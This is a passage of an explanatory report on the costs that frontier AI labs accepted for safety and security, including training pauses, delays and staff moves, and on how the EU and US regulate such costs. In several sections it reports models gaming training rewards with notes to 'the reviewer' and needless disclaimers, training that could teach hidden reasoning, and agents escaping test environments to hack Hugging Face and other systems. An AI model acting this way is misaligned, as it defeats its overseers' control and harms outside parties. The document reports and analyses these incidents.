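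### When customers push against safeguards

In that case, customers wanted privacy and a weaker safeguard was a side effect, whereas the US Defense Department objected to the restrictions themselves. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can cause a company to lose defence work.

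Courts have disagreed about whether the government could legally do this. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

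The restrictions Anthropic wanted would have used almost no computing power, but insisting on them risked losing a very large customer. Throughput measurements would not capture that risk. A competitor willing to sell without such restrictions could take the business, so the dispute gives other labs a reason to ask for less.

The court's reasoning could also affect other safeguards. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A lab needs some of that ability to update a classifier, block a dangerous request or cut off a customer who misuses the model. If more buyers saw this control as a threat, safeguards would make models harder to sell. It is unclear how far the argument extends, since any lab that runs its own models has similar control. The Pentagon is also an unusual customer, with legal powers that a bank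 or a hospital doesn't have.

Private customers push in the same direction, but less forcefully. Besides complaining about refusals, some want versions of models with fewer limits. Anthropic's exemptions are open to life scientists as well as security teams. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber through a trusted-access programme at $20 per million input tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra. Its equivalent for life scientists costs the same as Astra, so Cyber's higher price may reflect its special abilities as much as access. Vetting customers can be better than blocking everyone or no one, but only if the lab can tell legitimate customers from dangerous ones.

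### Why buyers may not pay for protection

Seven providers shared caches among all their customers, which is an example of Anderson's used-car problem. Before Gu and colleagues ran their tests, a customer could have noticed any discount or extra speed, but not that the caches leaked information.

Cheap outside tests can change this. Each of Gu and colleagues' tests of a chat model cost at most $8.44, and most of the seven providers may have changed their practices as a result. Some other protections are easy to check without an audit. Developers can see the random text that OpenAI adds to its messages, and attestation lets customers of a confidential service check what software is running. Customers mostly have to trust the provider about regional processing, though a contract gives them some recourse if the provider breaks its promise.

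Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a lab's model weights are secure. A lab can't publish every detail of its defences without helping attackers, and a long period without a known theft might only mean that nobody noticed one.

Even buyers who could check a protection might not pay for it if the benefit goes to other people. For example, a developer who turns off OpenAI's random text saves a little bandwidth, but the people using the developer's app lose privacy. Customers have even less reason to pay for protecting model weights, and no surcharge in the price table covers this or preventing other customers' misuse. Labs have to fund those protections from general revenue, as OpenAI said it would with the 20% overhead of monitoring its models.

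## What have frontier labs given up so far?

Labs have funded protections that customers don't pay for directly, delayed models, and moved staff. Leike would count the delays as a time-to-deployment tax and the staff moves as a development tax. Almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of it is self-reported.

A delay that a lab accepts when nothing has gone wrong is better evidence of what it would do in ordinary competition than a delay that follows an incident. If a lab's model has just broken into another company's computers, the lab might stop training for a while to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits, even if it cared only about profit.

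### The first Claude and OpenAI's computing pledge

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it didn't want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when it was less far ahead of publicly available models.

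No incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and it may be the most expensive one any lab has accepted, because ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the meantime. But hardly anyone in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to gain that many users that quickly, so Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less than it did. It was also a small research company with little experience of selling products, so an earlier launch might not have matched ChatGPT's success.

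In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to align AI much smarter than humans. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much it delivered.

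Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, it would have given up less computing than it appeared to promise, because the pledge covered only computing secured by July 2023. If the company's computing grew fourfold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending is growing, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 5% of the total a year later and 1.25% the year after that. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could easily put it off whenever other teams needed chips.

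### What Anthropic gave up before July 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the most detailed record of what a lab gave up for safety and security before a public incident. Anthropic published it on 31 August, after several incidents, so the company had a reason to emphasise its earlier caution. Still, much of the account is specific and some of it is unflattering.

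In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the training tasks and went back to a version saved before the model learned these habits.

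By spring, Anthropic was producing these tasks, called environments, faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system. They flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Anthropic doesn't describe a halt in training, so it mainly lost a month in which its researchers could have added new tasks.

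Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort in early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

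Anthropic says it moved the 150 engineers three months before the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* lists the move alongside the company's response to the incidents, which could give the impression that they prompted it.

The salaries were a minor expense for Anthropic. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and spent three months on the work, the total would be $37.5 million, less than half a percent of the nearly $10 billion the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Postponing features may have cost more, though Anthropic gives no estimate. The company also had a strong commercial reason to do the work. It believed Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it would have lost much of its value if they had stolen the weights.

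Anthropic also lost sales by restricting access to Mythos Preview. In April, it announced that it wouldn't offer the model to the general public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave access to selected companies and other organisations so that they could fix their own systems first, and promised them up to $100 million in free usage. The lost revenue is hard to estimate, and may be smaller than demand for the model would suggest, because a lab that is short of chips can't serve a very large model to everyone anyway.

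The US government imposed some of the delays in this period. It had Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The suspensions show that a lab can survive several weeks without selling its best model, but they don't show that it would accept such a loss voluntarily.

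### The summer pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that OpenAI didn't name. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in response. The same day, OpenAI announced new rules for monitoring training, including monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers.

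Reports differ on what OpenAI paused and for how long, partly because it made two decisions. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. It also reports that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and that this run was still suspended on 18 August. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Halts Major AI Training Due to Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's story, combines the two decisions into a two-week pause of the largest run.

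The start date is also unclear. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, but Axios reported on 30 July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the breach forced the company to pause training. If the two-week pause had begun by then, it would have ended by about 13 August, before the announcement. OpenAI may have paused different kinds of training at different times.

OpenAI was responding both to the breach and to tests suggesting that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber abilities, the highest category in the company's safety policy. *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) described a broader slowdown while OpenAI overhauled its research and training systems, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources towards safety. Smaller training runs and evaluations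 continued throughout, and OpenAI released Astra in September.

The new protections soon failed. On 26 September, Kahn reported that agents had escaped a secure test environment again the previous weekend, and that OpenAI had again paused training to improve its security (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

On 30 July, soon after OpenAI's incidents came to light, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. This happened because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

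In response, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties, and briefly paused its own. It also paused training in riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic says the pause covered only the higher-risk environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, though some environments remained paused until they had a manual review or a better classifier.

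Both labs made these sacrifices only after their models had attacked real systems. Both were also reportedly preparing to go public, so investors would have been watching closely, and the pauses could be explained by ordinary business interests. But both labs went beyond a one-off pause. OpenAI's new monitoring alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically stops the run if they can't resolve the alert in that time, so false alarms could keep interrupting training.

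### Anthropic's November decisions

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced a larger set of sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei called for laws to slow the whole industry and listed what Anthropic was already doing alone:

- It had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
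- It had stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which pushed back some launches.
- It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
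- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Some news reports confused Anthropic's delay in pretraining with its pause in releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was delaying the release of its latest model by six weeks. The six-week delay applies to the start of pretraining for a model that doesn't exist yet. The pause in releases has no set end date and lasts until the classifiers are good enough. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that neither affects the models Anthropic already sells.

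Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month (13-week) lead, a six-week delay would use up 46% of it. Amodei also said the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that. These percentages assume that competitors lose no time. LessWrong reader RogerDearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), estimated that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have lost little or none of its lead over OpenAI.

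A delay in pretraining also leaves most of a lab's work unaffected. Anthropic could keep selling its current models, improving its methods and training existing models further. Leaving every research chip idle for six weeks would have wasted roughly $3 billion, assuming that research still took about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing budget, but nothing suggests that Anthropic left them all idle. Another reader, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

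The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low because research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use what researchers have learned since November.

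Lifland's estimate of two or three days is for how much later AI as a whole would reach a dangerous level. Anthropic could lose more sales than that, because its next model could still reach customers six weeks late. A delay can therefore be expensive for a lab while giving safety researchers across the industry little extra time.

The 14-day wait may eventually matter more. If a lab trains a new leading model every three months, it does about 15% of its capability research with the previous model instead of the newest one. The lab loses about 1.4% of its yearly research output if the newest model makes research 10% faster, and about 5% if it makes research 50% faster. Safety and security staff can use the new model immediately (Parekh 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Lifland projects that keeping the rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would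 delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the pretraining delay, so it counts as a cost accepted before an incident, but only barely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he gave the Hugging Face breach as one of two reasons for slowing down, and wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the breach had happened to it. Without that summer's incidents, Anthropic might well have started pretraining in November as planned.

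### How investors reacted

Anthropic's share price rose roughly 7% on the news when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Parekh, citing Reuters, reported a rise of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. The two figures are probably from slightly different times that morning.

This is weak evidence that investors reward safety. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen below their initial price of $83 and recovered. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, which the company hadn't confirmed. Some investors may have concluded that a company willing to wait six weeks must be well ahead. They may also have heard about the delay earlier, since on 24 November an Anthropic spokesperson had spoken to Axios about postponing pretraining.

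The rise counts against the idea that any voluntary delay will drive investors away. But Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A lab with that much cash can more easily wait six weeks than one that needs investors to fund its next training run.

### The record so far

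| Date | Lab | What it gave up | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic | Nearly a year of selling Claude | No incident |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | A pledge of 20% of the computing secured so far, reportedly not delivered | No incident |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Three days of training | Cheating during training |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | About a month of changes to training environments | Flaws found in training |
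| April to early summer 2026 | Anthropic | Work of about 150 product engineers and most new features | Growing risk of attack |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | General sales of Mythos Preview | The model's hacking abilities |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning, and longer for the largest run | Hugging Face breach and tests of Astra |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Several weeks of higher-risk reinforcement learning | Break-ins during tests |
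| September 2026 | OpenAI | A second pause in training | Another escape |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks before pretraining, over 100 technical staff and some launches | No incident at the time, but several that summer |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 all followed incidents, while Anthropic made several sacrifices before any incident. Anthropic has also published more about its internal decisions, which may explain part of the difference. Neither company seems to have put a revenue figure on any of these decisions. The clearest risk to revenue came from Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on military use, which endangered its Pentagon business.

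### Promises that depend on competitors

Some of the labs' recent actions go beyond what their written policies require. Several of these policies allow a lab to weaken its protections if a competitor operates without them.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that year that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the reasoning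 that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

That reasoning can be sound for one lab and still produce a bad result. If three labs each have such a clause and a fourth releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, each of the three can argue that its own safeguards no longer make much difference. All three may then drop them. The conditions in OpenAI's clause make this harder, because a company that must announce it is lowering its standards may lose customers and staff. No lab seems to have announced that it was using one of these clauses.

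In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures in place. Under the more flexible policy that replaced it, the company publishes plans and risk reports, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

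Anthropic repeated the point in June, saying that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Five months later, it delayed pretraining by six weeks without waiting for a rival to agree. This is consistent with its June position, since a six-week delay is far less than stopping. The delay also fits the February policy if Anthropic thought it was ahead, and Amodei's November essay mentions its "commercial lead". A lab that had fallen behind could follow the same policy without delaying at all.

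Google's and Meta's models also escaped from test environments that summer, as Johnson notes, yet neither company appears to have announced a training pause or a delay like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improving AI for a leap in its Gemini model. Companies may slow down without announcing it. But if Google lost no time, Anthropic's six-week delay set it back six weeks relative to Google, regardless of what happened at OpenAI.

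### Can one lab pull the others up?

Amodei's answer to this problem is the "race to the top", the idea that a successful, careful company can use competition to make its rivals more careful. He gives hiring as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

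If this works, measuring only a protection's computing overhead leaves out some of its benefits. Skilled researchers are scarce, and losing a few to a safer competitor could set a lab back more than a 1% overhead would. There is also some evidence from the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar pauses within two weeks of each other, both brought in the independent evaluation group METR, and both supported a public letter on pacing AI development. Nolan wrote in September that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. However, both had also just had similar incidents, so they might have made the same changes without influencing each other.

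Anthropic's influence is greatest when it is ahead, and Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices, and that even Anthropic's own practices are badly inadequate. The case for putting the lead above everything else is also weaker because, as Amodei concedes, a company in second place can still influence others, though less powerfully.

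Mowshowitz also questions Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious from outside. The table supports this mixed verdict. Anthropic delayed its first Claude model without an incident prompting it, but four years later it weakened its promise to hold back.

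### Are the steps too small or self-serving?

Many critics accept that Anthropic gave something up with the November steps but think the steps add far too little safety. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) estimates the benefit of the 14-day wait on generous assumptions. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach an AI that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, the rule delays that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström, a mathematician, argues that a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted alone. The difference roughly indicates how much longer a wait Amodei thinks a lab can accept when its rivals must wait too.

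Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Whether a longer unilateral delay makes sense depends mostly on what other labs would do during it. In RogerDearnaley's example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does, so Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. This argument depends on those figures being right, and any lab that trusts itself more than its rivals could use the same argument to justify continuing.

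Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in September that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever a competitor gets too close. Lifland doubts that even the longer waits Amodei wants would be enough, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

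Others suspect that the steps serve the company's own interests. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Some opponents of regulation accuse Amodei of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from competitors. Amodei replied, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, that the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier labs while helping smaller ones, such as by exempting companies below a certain revenue.

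Anthropic can benefit from these steps and still give something up. Better security protects its most valuable asset, and better classifiers may let it release models with fewer false alarms. But more than 100 capability researchers can't work on the next model while they improve its safeguards, whatever Anthropic's motive for moving them. Anthropic gives up less if AI can now do much of the work they left, and it had said only weeks earlier that AI was dramatically speeding up its research.

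*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models.

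OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the delay in pretraining.

According to the employees, both labs also have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A lab that pauses a release loses sales, but it can still use the model to speed up its own research, and competitors can't study the model or train on its answers. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

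The limits on internal use are therefore stronger evidence of a sacrifice than the delayed launches, but outsiders can't check them from public information. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. These evaluators may be able to see whether Anthropic really keeps new models out of capability research for 14 days. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay in pretraining if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

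## Can regulation make every competitor bear the cost?

A lab can accept a larger loss of performance from safety and security measures if the law makes its rivals do so too. How much this helps depends on how many rivals the law covers.

Suppose three equally fast labs split a market in proportion to their speed, as in the 2020 race model with many rounds. If one lab adopts a protection that leaves the other two 10% faster, its share falls from 33.3% to 31.3%. If a law requires one rival to adopt the protection too, the first lab's share recovers to 32.3%. It returns to 33.3% only if the law also covers the third lab.

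A rule that applies to every lab also makes it easier to pass the cost on to customers. A lab that raises its prices alone may lose customers to cheaper rivals. But if every lab's costs rise by 10%, they can all charge more, and customers will pay much of the added cost.

A law can also make labs prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, but only if it requires the protection itself. If it only requires a lab to publish its safety plan, outsiders learn more, but the lab can still choose a weak plan.

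### How European companies responded to a privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a well-studied example of a rule that applies to all competitors. It requires companies to secure personal data, keep records of how they use it, report breaches, and correct or delete a person's data on request.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) studied the GDPR's effects using a large cloud company's records from 2015 to 2021, which showed how much data tens of thousands of firms stored each month and how much computing they used. It compared EU firms with similar US firms in the same industry, before and after the law. This comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in cloud prices.

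Two years after the law took effect, EU firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than expected from the comparison with US firms. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe what the law cost each firm, so they estimated how firms respond to ordinary price changes, then calculated how large a hidden price increase would explain the drop in storage. They found an average increase of 22% in the cost of data.

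| Industry | Increase in the cost of data | Increase in total variable production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Total costs rose very little because data is a small part of what most firms spend, but the increase across all EU firms in these industries was €18.1 billion a year. A similar increase in the cost of computing would raise an AI lab's total costs much more, because computing is one of its largest expenses. If inference for customers is nearly a third of a lab's computing bill, a 22% overhead on inference adds about 7% to the bill.

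The study is good evidence that firms will bear a substantial cost when the law leaves them little choice. It is also good evidence that they respond partly by doing less of whatever the law makes expensive. AI labs might do the same. If a law made it expensive to sell a very capable model but not to use it internally, some labs would probably keep more of their models for internal use.

The study doesn't show that the law made anyone's data safer. Firms that store less data have less to lose in a breach, but Demirer and colleagues didn't count breaches or try to measure the benefits of privacy. They also excluded multinational companies, which resemble frontier labs more closely than the firms they studied.

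The GDPR didn't impose the same cost on everyone, either. It requires firms to take "appropriate" security measures, considering the risks and the cost, and leaves them to decide what is appropriate. Costs rose less for larger firms and for those that used more computing relative to their data. A vague rule can therefore apply to every competitor and still cost some much more than others.

### What the EU requires of AI developers

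The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties require protection as well as disclosure, but "adequate" is vague enough that a lab could argue that confidential computing is unnecessary, or that its existing classifiers are good enough.

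A code of practice published in July 2025 explains some of the Act's requirements in more detail. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter also covers physical security and insider threats.

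A company that signs this chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale, though the office can allow a short delay. In the report, the company must justify accepting the remaining risks and describe its safeguards and their limitations. It must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The company can replace a listed security measure if it explains how the alternative achieves the same goal, so it can look for the cheapest way to comply.

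Under the code, labs should also report changes such as a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to understand. A lab can still adopt a more efficient design that has this effect, but it has to account for the lost visibility when it justifies the risk.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the European Commission's list of signatories, and neither is any major Chinese lab. Meta and the Chinese labs still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, because it applies to providers wherever they are based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

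On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any AI developer under these rules yet.

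The office may struggle to check what labs tell it. The new enforcement team had 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). A Pour Demain report recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office also gave the code's signatories some leeway at first. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they may need time to put the cybersecurity measures in place, and that the office won't necessarily treat a delay as a broken commitment.

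### What US law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Developers that train models above a computing threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure their model weights. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

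A developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published plan, but the law doesn't penalize weak plans. A lab could face a penalty for turning off a 20% monitoring system it had promised to run, but not for leaving that system out of its plan, so some labs may promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. As amended, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported all three laws because it was too early to know which protections to require, but that it was now time for binding rules.

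No federal law requires every frontier lab to adopt a particular safeguard. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that aimed for voluntary cooperation between companies and the government. The White House has since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators with employee-like access, according to Amodei.

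| Measure | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Enforceable from | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Protections and incident reports | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 | Requests for information |
| EU code of practice | Detailed protections and reports, for companies that sign | None of its own | Voluntary | Serves as evidence of compliance with the Act |
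| California SB 53 | A published plan, which the lab must follow, and incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No publicly known fines |
| New York RAISE Act | A published plan and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| US executive order | Voluntary cooperation | None for declining to cooperate | Voluntary | None |

### Are the fines larger than the cost of protection?

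The illustrative lab spends $10 billion a year on inference, so a 1% overhead costs it $100 million a year, or about $270,000 a day. The largest fine for one violation would equal less than four days of that overhead under SB 53 and about 11 days under the RAISE Act. A regulator might find many violations, but fines of this size matter mostly because they bring bad publicity.

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the rule for EU fines. If the lab has no other revenue, 3% of its turnover is $600 million, enough to pay for the 1% overhead for six years. How well this deters the lab depends on how likely it is to receive the fine:

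| Overhead avoided | Yearly saving | Yearly chance of the maximum fine needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | 17% |
| 3% | $300 million | 50% |
| 6% | $600 million | 100% |
| 10% | $1 billion | Even a certain fine is too small |

In practice, the chance would have to be higher, because few companies receive the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and it can fine a company only for acting intentionally or negligently. A lab might also save money for several years before anyone notices the violation. So fines alone could make a 1% overhead worth accepting, but probably not a 10% one.

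Losing access to the European market would be a much stronger threat. If EU customers bring in a fifth of the lab's revenue, they pay $4 billion a year and cost $2 billion to serve. A one-year ban would cost the lab $2 billion in profit, more than three times the maximum fine. To avoid it, the lab might accept even a 10% overhead on all its inference, which would cost $1 billion a year.

A lab would save money if it could apply the protection only to European customers. That might work for classifiers or customer data protections, but not for weights, which the lab has to protect everywhere.

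### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has already shown that it can quickly impose a much larger cost than these fines. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department issued the order, citing undefined national security concerns.

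Anthropic responded by turning the models off for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The suspension lasted several weeks.

Neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have said how much revenue the suspension cost. If the suspended models brought in half of the illustrative lab's sales, each week of suspension would cost it about $190 million in revenue, nearly twice the yearly cost of a 1% overhead. The loss would be smaller if customers used the lab's older models instead, as Anthropic's customers could.

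The ban also hurt customers. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and some were using it to find weaknesses in their own software. More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that the ban left companies less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI.

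The order applied to one company and left its competitors free to sell to the same customers, which is almost the opposite of a rule that binds every lab. The government later made OpenAI delay and restrict GPT-5.6, but under separate terms for a different model. Labs can't prepare for orders like these by adopting a known protection, because nobody has told them what would be enough.

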